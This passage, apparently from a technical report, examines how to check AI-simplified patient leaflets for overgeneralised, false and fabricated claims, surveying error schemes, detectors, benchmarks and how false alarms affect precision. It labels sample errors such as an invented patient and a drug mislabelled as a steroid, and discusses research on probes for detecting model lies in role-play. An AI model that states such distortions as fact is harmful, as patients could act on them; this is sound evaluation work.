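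The objection is strongest against the present-tense rule. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and the summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them. The tense alone would mislead few readers. Another abstract said that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had diabetes during a past pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the change from association to cause is more serious. Their coding had no category for that change, so they might not have counted "lowered the risk" as an error. Their figures therefore include some harmless changes and miss some harmful ones.

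For a leaflet, how people read such sentences matters more than what the grammar strictly implies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion was worded as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

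Generics scored 0.36 points higher than past-tense versions and 0.30 points higher than hedged ones. These differences are real but modest. Laypeople read generics 0.32 points more broadly than psychologists did and 0.48 points more broadly than biomedical researchers did. About 93% of the laypeople had a bachelor's degree, so the gap could be wider for ordinary patients.

The study also tested a possible defence of generics, that scientists read them as shorthand for a more cautious claim. If so, experts should rate the generic and cautious versions about the same. But when a conclusion moved from generic to past tense, the psychologists' ratings fell by about half a point more than laypeople's. Putting c in the past tense would therefore do least for lay readers, who most need protecting, so a leaflet should also state who took part.

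The results also matter for LLM judges. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generics as even more widely applicable than laypeople did. When asked for the best way to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of the people who chose a wording. A judge with the same preference might not flag c unless its prompt specifically asks about population and certainty.

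### Grading additions, deletions and substitutions

Devaraj and colleagues proposed an early scheme for grading changes by severity. Crowd workers compared each simplified sentence with its original and gave it three grades, one each for inserted, deleted and substituted information. Grade 0 meant no change or a trivial one, grade 1 meant a nontrivial change that kept the main idea, and grade 2 meant a change that lost the main idea.

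Sentence c would probably get a 2 for substitution, because "prevents" replaces "fewer", and at least a 1 for deletion. Sentence d, the definition, might get a 1 for insertion, but so might e and f. The grades measure how far a sentence departs from the source, whether or not an addition is true. Devaraj and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "error" for everything the scheme picks up, including changes that may be acceptable in some simplification systems.

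That warning matters because even professional editors' work scored badly. In news stories that Newsela's editors had rewritten for the simplest reading level, workers gave 43% of the sentences a 2 for deletion and another 41% a 1. The editors had rewritten whole stories and sometimes moved information into a neighbouring sentence, which counted as a deletion because the workers compared single sentences.

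Substitutions were much rarer in the professional rewrites, at about 5% of sentences, but models often introduced them. One model, Access, did so in 27% of the Wikipedia sentences it simplified. Substitutions are the changes most like c, and automatic measures were worst at finding them. BERTScore, which compares two texts by the similarity of their words in context, had an absolute correlation of 0.75 with deletion grades but 0.13 with substitution grades. The older detectors FactCC and DAE did slightly better on substitutions, at 0.17 and up to 0.28.

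A classifier trained for the purpose also performed poorly. Its F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.52 for grade 2 deletions, 0.30 for insertions and 0.10 for substitutions. The training data had only 33 grade 2 substitutions, and the crowd workers often disagreed about that category.

### The SimpleText error types

In *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) went further and defined 14 types of error for SimpleText, a research competition on simplifying scientific text. Some types concern grammar, formatting or plain contradictions. The four most relevant here depend on which facts are in the source, which are in the simplified text, and which the intended reader needs. The table also includes two changes that don't count as errors.

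| Type | Meaning | Error? | Trial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | A broader term replaces a narrower one, and the claim no longer follows | Yes | Sentence c |
| Overspecification | A narrower term replaces a broader one, and the claim no longer follows | Yes | "The trial studied women with asthma." |
| Loss of informative content | The text leaves out a fact the reader needs | Yes | The leaflet never mentions the usual inhaler |
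| Out-of-scope generation | The text adds a fact the reader doesn't need | Yes | Sentence f |
| Clarification | The text adds a fact the reader needs | No | Sentence d |
| Summarisation | The text leaves out a fact the reader doesn't need | No | The leaflet omits the number 412 |

This scheme accepts sentence d because patients need the definition. It does not accept sentence e on the same grounds, because it assumes that every needed fact is true and has a separate label for claims that contradict general knowledge. But the scheme works only if somebody has decided what the reader needs. Vendeville and colleagues say that this depends on the audience, and that technical details a language learner doesn't need may be essential for somebody trying to understand the research.

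The definition of overgeneralisation is worded to require that the new claim contradict the source, but the accompanying formula requires only that the claim not follow from the source. Sentence c clearly meets the formula, but whether it contradicts the report depends on how one reads "prevents". The hospital should use the formula, because otherwise an annotator could argue that c isn't an error.

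Even then, some cases are debatable. Vendeville and colleagues count the change from "Insects like bees and butterflies are vital for pollination" to "Insects are vital for pollination" as overgeneralisation, but many readers would accept the shorter sentence as a fair generalisation. The same pair also appears as an example of lost content, so annotators can reasonably choose either label or both.

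Ten annotators applied the scheme to 2,659 sentences that language models had simplified from scientific abstracts. They found no error in 820 sentences (31%). A sentence could have several errors.

| Error | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Loss of informative content | 19.6% |
| Out-of-scope generation | 15.7% |
| Contradicts the source | 13.5% |
| Overgeneralisation | 11.5% |
| Overspecification | 5.1% |
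| Contradicts general knowledge | 0.9% |

Overgeneralisation was about 13 times as common as claims that contradict general knowledge, so a detector that looked only for such contradictions would miss most of the errors.

These figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. On a separate set of 104 sentences, each labelled by five people, Fleiss' kappa was 0.34 for whether a sentence was free of errors and 0.26 for whether it had a simplification error, the group that includes the four types above. For information errors, which are contradictions and changes of topic, kappa was 0.02, barely better than chance.

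### How well programs find these errors

*Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes research teams' attempts to reproduce these labels automatically. In Task 2.2, each program received a source sentence and its simplified version and had to identify which types of error were present. The organisers tested the programs on the 2,659 labelled sentences. The table gives F1 scores for the best entry in each row and for GPT-4o, which one team prompted with the annotation scheme.

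| Label | Best entry | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Fluency | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Format and stray text | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Information errors | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Simplification errors | 0.37 | 0.29 |

A program that called every sentence error-free would score 0.47 in the first row, so 0.76 is a real improvement. The last row is harder to interpret because the scoring method is unclear. The overview describes scoring each group of errors as a whole, in which case a program that reported a simplification error in every sentence would score about 0.61, easily beating the best entry. But the overview's other figures fit an average over the separate error types better, and the same program would then score about 0.23. Under either method, the programs were far better at recognising error-free sentences than at identifying what was wrong with the others.

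The training data may be part of the problem. The organisers started with simplified sentences that people had marked as error-free, then used simple programs and language models to insert chosen errors. This produced 42,392 training sentences without expensive hand labelling. The inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, like the errors planted in tests of PlainQAFact.

Some of the generated errors used to train detectors may not be errors. In one training example, the source says that a European privacy law imposes "strict constraints" and "severe consequences such as legal and monetary penalties". The simplified version says that the law "sets strict rules" and "imposes penalties for violations". It is labelled an overgeneralisation, but most editors would call it a fair simplification. If many of the training sentences are like this, a detector trained on them will learn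 to flag fair simplifications. One example can't show how common the problem is, but anyone who trains a detector on generated errors should read a few hundred of them first.

Synthetic data can't explain all of the poor results. GPT-4o apparently worked from the written scheme without training on the synthetic sentences, yet it also did badly on information and simplification errors. Devaraj and colleagues found artificial errors useful, since without them their classifier's F1 was close to zero for some grades of insertion and substitution. Vendeville and colleagues also blame subtle, overlapping labels and the rarity of some errors. Poor agreement between annotators probably matters a lot too.

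The organisers also warn that some of the labelled "errors" may be acceptable in simplification, so a program can lose marks for correctly accepting a fair generic. The entries date from 2025. Current models would probably do better, but these labels would make the improvement hard to measure.

### What a program can do and what needs a specialist

A program can do the mechanical part of the checklist by comparing numbers and durations, and by searching the leaflet for "adults", "moderate", "usual inhaler" and "placebo" or simpler words for them. It can also flag places where "may" has disappeared, "was associated with" has become "lowers", or a result has changed to the present tense. An LLM judge can then answer the seven questions one at a time, quoting the words in the report that support each answer. Asking separate questions should work better than asking once whether the leaflet is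 accurate, though the hospital would have to test this on its own leaflets.

Vendeville and colleagues suggest letting programs filter out error-free sentences so people can examine a sample of the rest. This is a sensible way to compare simplification systems, but it is too risky for a medical leaflet. If the best entry's precision and recall were equal, almost a quarter of the sentences it cleared would contain an error. The hospital can use the program to decide which sentences a pharmacist reads first, but the pharmacist should still read them all.

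A specialist also has to judge which details matter. A program can detect that "moderate" has disappeared, but deciding whether the result is likely to hold for people with mild or severe disease takes knowledge of asthma. The specialist may also need to read beyond the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of claims in different parts of research papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, so a leaflet that matches the abstract can still overstate the research.

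Readers' approval cannot replace this review. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific backgrounds found the model's version easier to understand than the original in 73 of 92 judgements. Experts still edited the simplified texts to preserve their scientific meaning.

But researchers read generics in their own field more narrowly than laypeople do, so a pharmacist may take "prevents attacks" to mean "makes attacks less frequent" and let c through. The hospital can guard against this by asking a few patients what they would do after reading the sentence. If any of them think they could stop using their usual inhaler, it needs rewriting.

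## Telling figurative and invented text from false assertion

Sentence g, "Picture the airways as pinched hoses", doesn't claim that airways are hoses, so it can't be false in the way that e can. Before checking whether a sentence is true, a fact-checker has to decide whether it asserts anything as fact. Detectors often skip this step. For example, the retrieval checker SAFE turned a comparison with a superhero cape into a claim to search for.

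### Sentences that take a fact for granted

A leaflet can contain many sentences that nobody should check word for word, but most of them still depend on some fact that needs checking.

| Kind | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Picture the airways as pinched hoses. | Asthma narrows the airways. |
| Hypothetical example | Imagine a man who has five attacks a year. With the drug he might have four. | The drop matches the trial. |
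| Fiction | "Time to open up!" said Tio the inhaler. | The drug opens the airways. |
| Opinion | A drop of a fifth is good news. | Attacks fell by about a fifth. |
| Reported speech | The researchers called the result promising. | The researchers said this. |
| Question | Why did all nine hospitals see fewer attacks? | There were nine hospitals. |

The last two examples would fail. The trial report contains no remark by the researchers, and the question presupposes sentence f. Under clause 2 of the hospital's rule, annotators skip questions and comparisons that state no fact, so the hospital should add that anything a question presupposes counts as a claim.

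An analogy can also mislead without containing a false statement. Tiotropium is a drug for daily use, and patients need a different inhaler for sudden symptoms, but "Think of tiotropium as a fire extinguisher" suggests that they should reach for it during an attack. A reviewer should ask what a patient would do after reading the comparison.

### The made-up patient

Made-up people are harder to judge. Compare these two passages:

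> Imagine Maria, who has ten asthma attacks a year. With tiotropium she might have eight.

> Maria had ten asthma attacks a year. With tiotropium she had eight.

The arithmetic in both passages fits the trial. But readers will take the second Maria for a real patient, probably someone in the trial, and she doesn't exist. The second passage is therefore a fabrication, while the first is a fair illustration.

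Two questions separate figurative and invented text from false assertion. The first is whether a reasonable reader who saw the sentence alone would take it as a report of fact. If so, the second is whether the surrounding text signals otherwise clearly enough for that reader to notice. A reasonable reader wouldn't take the hoses in g literally, so g passes at the first question. That reader could take either Maria for a real person, but the surrounding text signals otherwise for only one of them, so only that one passes.

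"The trial may have run in nine hospitals" is a guess about the real trial, so adding "may" doesn't make it acceptable under the hospital's rule. "Imagine a trial in nine hospitals", by contrast, makes no claim about the real trial.

If "Imagine Maria" appears on the first page and "Maria's lungs improved by 30%" on the third, some readers will have forgotten that she is invented. A detector that receives one sentence at a time checks the claim about her lungs without the word "Imagine", so it needs the whole passage. Signaling that Maria is invented also doesn't excuse a distortion. "Imagine Maria, whose attacks stopped when she took tiotropium" exaggerates the trial's result just as c does.

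The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) instead uses intention to separate creativity, which it describes as deliberate, from hallucination, which it says neither the designer nor the user intended. It adds that creativity need not sacrifice accuracy. Intention is a poor test for a leaflet, because if an editor asks a model to invent a patient and the leaflet presents her as real, the invention is deliberate but patients are still misled.

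### When a writer only quotes a claim

Reported speech causes false alarms in practice. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for detecting errors in peer reviews. A reviewer's claim counts as hallucinated if the submitted paper contradicts it or doesn't support it. To create training examples, a language model inserted errors into human-written reviews.

They then ran a detector trained on these examples over 13,803 real reviews from a 2024 conference and inspected 200 of its flags. Only 11 were genuine errors. Some false alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated or unsupported claims from the paper they were assessing, sometimes to criticise them. The inserted errors in the training examples included exaggerations, so the detector may have learned to flag exaggerated wording regardless of who made the claim.

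Quotation can't explain all the false alarms, because real errors were rare. In a separate set of 1,161 reviews, two experts found hallucinations in only 20.

| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the inserted errors | 20 | 252 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 19 | 337 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 3 |

Claude raised only three false alarms, which suggests that a strong general model can handle quotation and criticism far better than the trained detector. It also missed three errors, but with so few errors in the test, the difference between catching 17 and catching 20 is uncertain.

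Two of the errors that Lin and colleagues confirmed in the larger set show why detectors still need to check the wording of quotations and the premises of questions. One reviewer quoted a sentence from the paper under review but changed "maximax" to "minimax", then accused the paper of contradicting itself. Another asked why a threshold was 0.5, but the paper had set it at 0.2.

Suppose the trial report had quoted a doctor calling tiotropium "a miracle", and the leaflet read, "One doctor called it a miracle, but attacks fell by only a fifth." A checker should confirm that the doctor said it, then determine whether the leaflet endorses the remark, which it clearly doesn't here.

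### Detectors on science stories

*Hallucination or Creativity* (Argese, Lisena and Troncy, 2026) tested several detectors on stories written by a language model from scientific papers for particular audiences. One of them, MIRAGE, rewrites a passage several times and treats an idea as hallucinated if it changes or disappears. It consistently flagged explanatory metaphors and plain-language rewording. A GPT 5.1 judge was closer to human opinion but still flagged harmless background because the source paper didn't mention it.

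They also built a hybrid detector, which looked for the story's names, acronyms and numbers in the most similar sentences of the paper. One story introduced a medical imaging system called HERMES by comparing it to Hermes, the swift messenger of the Greek gods. The detector flagged the comparison but missed a real error in the same story, which expanded "FM" as "flash memory" when the paper meant "foundation models". A stricter threshold would catch more real errors but also flag more legitimate text, and Argese and colleagues found no setting that worked reliably.

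The only detector they kept was a simple search for people and organisations that the paper didn't mention. It caught invented authors without flagging metaphors, but it can't detect a false scientific claim. It would also flag Maria whether or not the text introduced her with "imagine". These findings come from reading a selection of stories rather than counting errors, so they show how the detectors fail but not how often.

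### Novelty and usefulness

Researchers have proposed more general signals for telling creativity from error. Creative ideas are commonly defined as both new and useful, which suggests that a fabrication would be new but useless.

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) turned this into a measurement by putting the same question to a model 50 times, using only questions with at least three correct answers. The hallucination score was the share of wrong answers, and the creativity score was the number of different correct answers. If five replies to "Name a bronchodilator" were tiotropium, salbutamol, salbutamol again, ipratropium and penicillin, the creativity score would be 3 and the hallucination score 20%.

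Making the models' output more random raised both scores, and larger models tended to score higher on both. The four models were Llama versions with 1 to 13 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The bigger problem for a detector is that the method needs a list of correct answers. Anyone who has that list can already tell which answers are wrong, and no such list exists for analogies.

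Usefulness can't substitute for truth either. The second Maria is new and may help patients understand the result better than a percentage would, but she is still a fabrication.

Nor do creativity and error always rise together. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, applied three methods for reducing hallucination to models that were writing programs or stories:

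- Having the model question and revise its own draft made the output more varied for most models, by up to about 12%.
- Subtracting the predictions of the model's earlier layers from those of a later one made it slightly less varied, by up to about 8%.
- Giving the model retrieved documents, which they tried only on programming, made little difference.

They measured creativity but not how many factual errors remained, so the results don't show that a model can produce more varied text with fewer errors on the same task. The results do cast doubt on the idea that reducing hallucination must make a model dull.

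### Variation between repeated answers

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect hallucinations in 2024, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when someone asks the same question repeatedly. If a model is guessing, its guesses should differ. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Canada. "Toronto" and "The answer is Toronto" belong together, while "Montreal" needs its own group.
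3. Add up the probability p<sub>i</sub> of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy.

H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>

The table applies this to invented samples of ten answers, with every answer equally probable and natural logarithms.

| Request | Answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is tiotropium? | Ten say a bronchodilator | 0 |
| What is tiotropium? | Five say a bronchodilator, three a steroid, two an antihistamine | 1.03 |
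| What is tiotropium? | Ten say a steroid | 0 |
| Suggest a comparison for narrowed airways. | Ten different comparisons | 2.30 |

The harmless comparisons score more than twice as high as the confused answers about the drug. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, as a reliable model would. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when every answer had the same meaning, the answers were wrong nearly half the time.

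Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) use the same calculation, semantic entropy, to measure creativity in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*. They gave models problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects and sampled ten possible next steps at each stage. On 50 of these problems, three people judged which of two models had the broader range of ideas. Semantic entropy matched their judgments moderately well (kappa of 0.56) and better than four simpler measures of variety did. Tan and colleagues point out that these tasks have many good answers, so variation needn't indicate error.

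A high score can therefore mean that the model is probably guessing on one request and that it has many ideas on another, and nobody can tell which from the number alone. The score can still help once somebody has decided that a sentence asserts a fact. If the hospital asked its model ten times how many hospitals took part in the trial and got nine, twelve and "not stated", it would have good reason to distrust f. But asking for an example patient ten times would produce ten different people, whether or not the leaflet introduced them with "imagine".

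### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates it at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The one in *Grounding Probes* (2026) takes the hidden states at one layer, averages them over the tokens of the response to get a vector h, and calculates:

P(hallucinated) = σ(w · h + b)

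Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a probability. The model that supplies the hidden states can differ from the one that wrote the text, so a hospital could use a probe even if a closed commercial model wrote its leaflets.

A probe can learn only the distinction in its training labels, and researchers label fiction in incompatible ways. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) labels "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true because it is true in the story. Probes trained on ordinary facts also ranked statements that were true in a story above false ones, so a high truth score doesn't mean a statement describes the real world. These probes performed almost at chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person.

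By contrast, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, label fictional statements neither true nor false, including one that places Bikini Bottom, a city from a children's cartoon, in the Pacific Ocean. They use a type of probe from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). That paper found ordinary linear classifiers unreliable and added a "neither" class for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor refutes. This class might help with g, but it also includes statements about places and drugs that the researchers made up, so putting the two Marias and the nine hospitals in the same class would be consistent with the probe's training.

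In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) treat false statements made in character as lies. They had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They then tested whether existing probes ranked true answers above false ones. The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

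| Training data for the probe | True answers from a normal assistant, false ones in character | Both under the character's prompt | Wrong answers follow a formatting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Their new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

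A probe could get the good scores in the first column by recognising the prompt. When both answers had the same prompt, some probes scored below chance. In the last test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it, and the older probes in the table nearly always rated the wrong one higher. They had apparently learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions, which usually goes with truth in their training data.

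The new probe avoided this because its training included instructions to answer wrongly. But to get a perfect score here, it would have to flag every false line that a character speaks. Von Klinski and colleagues chose that definition for safety, since users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. The definition is sensible for catching a chatbot that has slipped into a harmful persona, but bad for checking a children's leaflet in which an inhaler talks.

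A model's internal activity may help distinguish pretending from being mistaken. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and measured how a truth probe scored claims from the period that are now known to be false. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, training Llama 3.3 70B to stay in character raised these scores by only 0.05. The model made these claims, but its internal activity still mostly marked them as false.

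An honest error should look different, because the model's internal activity would mark it as true. But this would at best separate pretence from error, not a hypothetical Maria from a fabricated one, because the model invented both. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model treats it as true.

The closest work to a creativity probe is by Banerjee and colleagues, who trained probes to predict whether a model was about to write an unusual program. Probes on early layers predicted this best. Tests can show whether an unusual program works, but there is no equivalent test for whether the patient described in a leaflet exists.

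### Good stories can mislead

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confabulation* that hallucinated text has some value because it resembles storytelling, which helps people make sense of things. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to estimate how much a text reads like a story, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three collections of dialogue.

| Collection | Writer of the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Truthful |
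|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies read more like stories than faithful ones do in FaithDial, BEGIN and HaluEval. But the gap nearly vanishes in HaluEval, the only collection of the three in which a modern chatbot wrote all the hallucinated replies. In FaithDial, people wrote them. The story-likeness scores of hallucinated and faithful replies also overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, using them to detect hallucinations would give an AUROC of about 0.65 on FaithDial and BEGIN and 0.53 on HaluEval, and would also penalise honest stories.

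A more serious problem with the argument for their value is that a persuasive story can do harm when it is false. Sui and colleagues cite research showing that stories often persuade people better than arguments do, particularly about health. "Maria threw away her old inhaler and never looked back" could do more harm than sentence c, because patients may remember Maria long after they have forgotten the statistics. Sui and colleagues didn't test whether people benefit from hallucinated stories, and they acknowledge that this needs experiments with human readers.

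### Testing the signals on matched pairs

None of these experiments tested whether a signal can separate openly invented text from fabrication. Tan and colleagues measured semantic entropy on creative tasks, and He and colleagues counted creative answers only on factual questions. The probe studies included fiction and role-play, but they didn't compare passages openly presented as invented with passages that weren't.

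The hospital could make such a comparison with a few dozen pairs like the two Marias, with the same details in both versions, along with some true patient stories and some false definitions. The signals should vary, from "imagine" and "suppose" to a heading such as "A made-up example", because otherwise a detector that only searched for one word could pass every test. A few patients should also read the passages and say which people they think are real. If they believe in a Maria whom the writer meant as an example, the leaflet needs a clearer signal, even if the detector accepted it.

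## Running the checks in order and measuring false alarms

A drug formulary can confirm the definition in d, but a careless checker could also use it to excuse the exaggeration in c. The hospital therefore has to decide which check to run on which sentence. One way is to ask five questions about each sentence, in this order:

1. Does the sentence state or presuppose anything as fact? If not, accept it.
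2. Is each claim about the trial or about the world?
3. Does the evidence that the hospital's rule names for that kind of claim support it?
4. Is the claim wider, stronger or more certain than the evidence?
5. If the claim adds something to the report, does the hospital's rule allow it?

| Sentence | Claim is about | Evidence | Wider or stronger? | Addition allowed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
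| a (cut attacks by about a fifth) | Trial | Report supports it | No | Nothing added | Accept |
| b (a lung disease) | Trial | Report and dictionary support it | No, only vaguer | Nothing added | Accept |
| c (prevents attacks) | Trial | Report supports a weaker claim | Yes | – | Reject: distorted |
| d (bronchodilator) | World | Formulary confirms it | No | Yes, a definition | Accept |
| e (steroid) | World | Formulary contradicts it | – | – | Reject: false |
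| f (nine hospitals) | Trial | Report doesn't mention it | – | – | Reject: fabricated |
| g (pinched hoses) | World: asthma narrows the airways | Formulary confirms it | No | Yes, an explanation | Accept |

Sorting the claims before looking for evidence keeps f away from the medical references. The scope question follows the search because a reviewer needs the supporting passage to compare with the claim. The hospital's rule comes last so that the log separates false additions from true ones the hospital doesn't want. If the hospital later relaxes its rule, it can restore the true ones without looking them up again. A hospital with less time could apply the rule earlier and skip the search for sentences it would delete anyway.

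This order combines methods from separate studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. VeriGray's decision tree and PlainQAFact's sorting step each cover part of it, but neither includes a check on whether the reader should get the addition.

False alarms can also add up, because a good sentence has to pass all three checks, on evidence, scope and permission. If each check wrongly rejected 2% of good sentences, and the mistakes were independent, the sequence would reject nearly 6%. Mistakes on the first question can instead let errors through. If a judge takes a false claim for a figure of speech, the claim skips every later check.

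A common alternative is to run several detectors at once and combine their scores. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) combines a trained classifier, a similarity measure, an entailment model and a language model's reasoning. This may average out some of the detectors' separate mistakes, but it doesn't help with d if every detector has only the trial report.

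### What false alarms do to precision

Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 leaflet sentences with a detector that has only the trial reports. All the numbers here are invented.

| Kind of sentence | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| True addition | 90 | 70% | 63 |
| Supported by the report | 850 | 5% | 42.5 |

The detector raises about 154 flags, and 48 of them are errors:

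precision = 48 / (48 + 63 + 42.5) = 31%

The detector flags more true additions than errors. Suppose the hospital lets it look up definitions, and the share of true additions flagged drops from 70% to 15%. The detector finds the same 48 errors but raises only 104 flags, so precision rises to 46% and the pharmacist has a third fewer flags to read. Other improvements to the original detector would help less.

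| Change | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 154 | 31% |
| Flag 95% of errors instead of 80% | 163 | 35% |
| Flag 2% of supported sentences instead of 5% | 128 | 38% |
| Flag 15% of true additions instead of 70% | 104 | 46% |
| Make both of the last two changes | 79 | 61% |

Balanced accuracy shows little of this gain. It rises only from 84% to 87% when the detector looks up definitions, because the 90 true additions are a small part of the 940 acceptable sentences. On a benchmark that leaves out true additions, as VeriGray's main scores do, balanced accuracy would be 87.5% with or without the lookup, so someone choosing a detector by that score would have no reason to add it.

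Precision also depends on the text. In the PlainFact summaries, about 29% of sentences were explanations with no match in the research abstract. If the hospital's 1,000 sentences included 290 true additions and the same 60 errors, the original detector's precision would be 17%, and the lookup would raise it to 39%. Precision also falls when the writing model makes fewer errors. With 20 errors and the original 90 additions, only 13% of the flags would be right, even though the detector had not changed. To predict its workload, a hospital therefore needs to know the flag rate for each kind of sentence and how often each kind occurs in its own leaflets.

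### A competition that rewarded copying

Flag rates mean little if the labels are wrong. In Task 2.1 of the 2025 SimpleText competition, programs had to find "spurious" sentences, those whose content didn't come from the source. Vendeville and colleagues automatically labelled simplified texts from earlier competitions, counting a sentence as spurious if more than 10% of its tokens had no match in the source.

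This rule mostly measures rewording. One new word is enough for an eight-word sentence to be labeled spurious. If only identical words count as matches, all seven sentences from the leaflet would be labeled spurious, including the fair summary in (a), where 8 of the 11 words are new. About 90% of the competition's sentences got this label.

A program that flagged every sentence would therefore have a precision of about 90% and a recall of 100%. Its F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, would be about 0.95. The table compares it with some of the actual entries. Programs had to do the task once without the source and once with it.

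| Entry | Source available? | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything (calculated) | No | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Fixed rules, equal best F1 | No | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Trained model, best F1 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fixed rules, including a test for copying | Yes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Yes | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Entailment model | Yes | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Both entries with fixed rules came from one team, which found the rules by looking for patterns in the training data (Collado-Montañez, Ortiz-Zambrano and colleagues, 2025, *SINAI in SimpleText CLEF 2025*). Only 1,399 of the 13,514 training sentences had the label "not spurious". Of these, 790 were exact or near copies of text in the source, and 244 were just a full stop. All 1,241 sentences that ended in a double space had the label "spurious".

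Their simplest program applied rules for one-word sentences and double spaces, then labelled everything else spurious. This matched the best F1 without the source. With the source, they added a rule that accepted near copies. The resulting program had a higher AUROC than any other entry in the organisers' table, although none of its rules checked whether a sentence was true.

The best F1 of 0.99 is just as hard to interpret, because a trained model can reach it by learning the 10% rule. GPT-4o may have scored lower partly because it accepted fair paraphrases that were labeled as errors. Marturi and Elwazzan's combined detector had an AUROC of 0.68 with the source, against 0.65 for their trained classifier alone, but with these labels the comparison is weak evidence about whether combining methods helps.

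The organisers were addressing a real problem. In 2024, 17 of the 36 submissions added whole unsupported sentences to at least a tenth of their outputs, and some left in remarks such as "Here's the simplified sentence". The 10% rule flags these, along with almost every legitimate rewording. Vendeville and colleagues acknowledge that the high share of spurious sentences may partly explain the scores obtained without the source, but still conclude that programs can detect this kind of distortion with high accuracy. The results support the narrower conclusion that programs can recognise a sentence that is nearly a copy.

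### The 2026 results

The organisers changed the labels for 2026. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) lists five types of error: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. Most sentences now have none of these. The best team reached a document-level macro F1 of 0.82, and Condrey came second among the teams with 0.81. Macro F1 is usually the average of the two classes' F1 scores. If that is the case here, a program that flags everything can't score above 0.5, so 0.82 is more meaningful than the previous year's 0.95.

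Condrey's scores also fell on new data. The best version, an entailment model that Condrey trained further on 350,000 labelled pairs, scored 0.92 on the development data and 0.81 on the test data. An earlier version, which used measurements such as a sentence's share of new words and its position in the document, fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Surface clues like these seem to carry over less well than a comparison of meaning, though a single team's results can't establish that.

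The names of the new labels don't show how an annotator should treat a correct definition. The plan's title, *CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)* (2026), suggests that the organisers didn't want additions, so sentence d might count as an ungrounded injection. A hospital that allows definitions should read the labelling guidelines before choosing a detector by its rank in this competition.

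### Automatic labels in other benchmarks

Quiz-style benchmarks have a similar weakness. Researchers often score detectors against labels from a program that compares each answer with a short reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues also used their 900 hand-labelled answers to test some simpler programs that people use for this labelling. The table adds up their results for the three models that wrote the answers.

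| Source of the labels | Acceptable answers called hallucinated (of 499) | Wrong answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, usual pass mark of 0.5 | 468 | 6 |
| Entailment, best pass mark | 187 | 120 |
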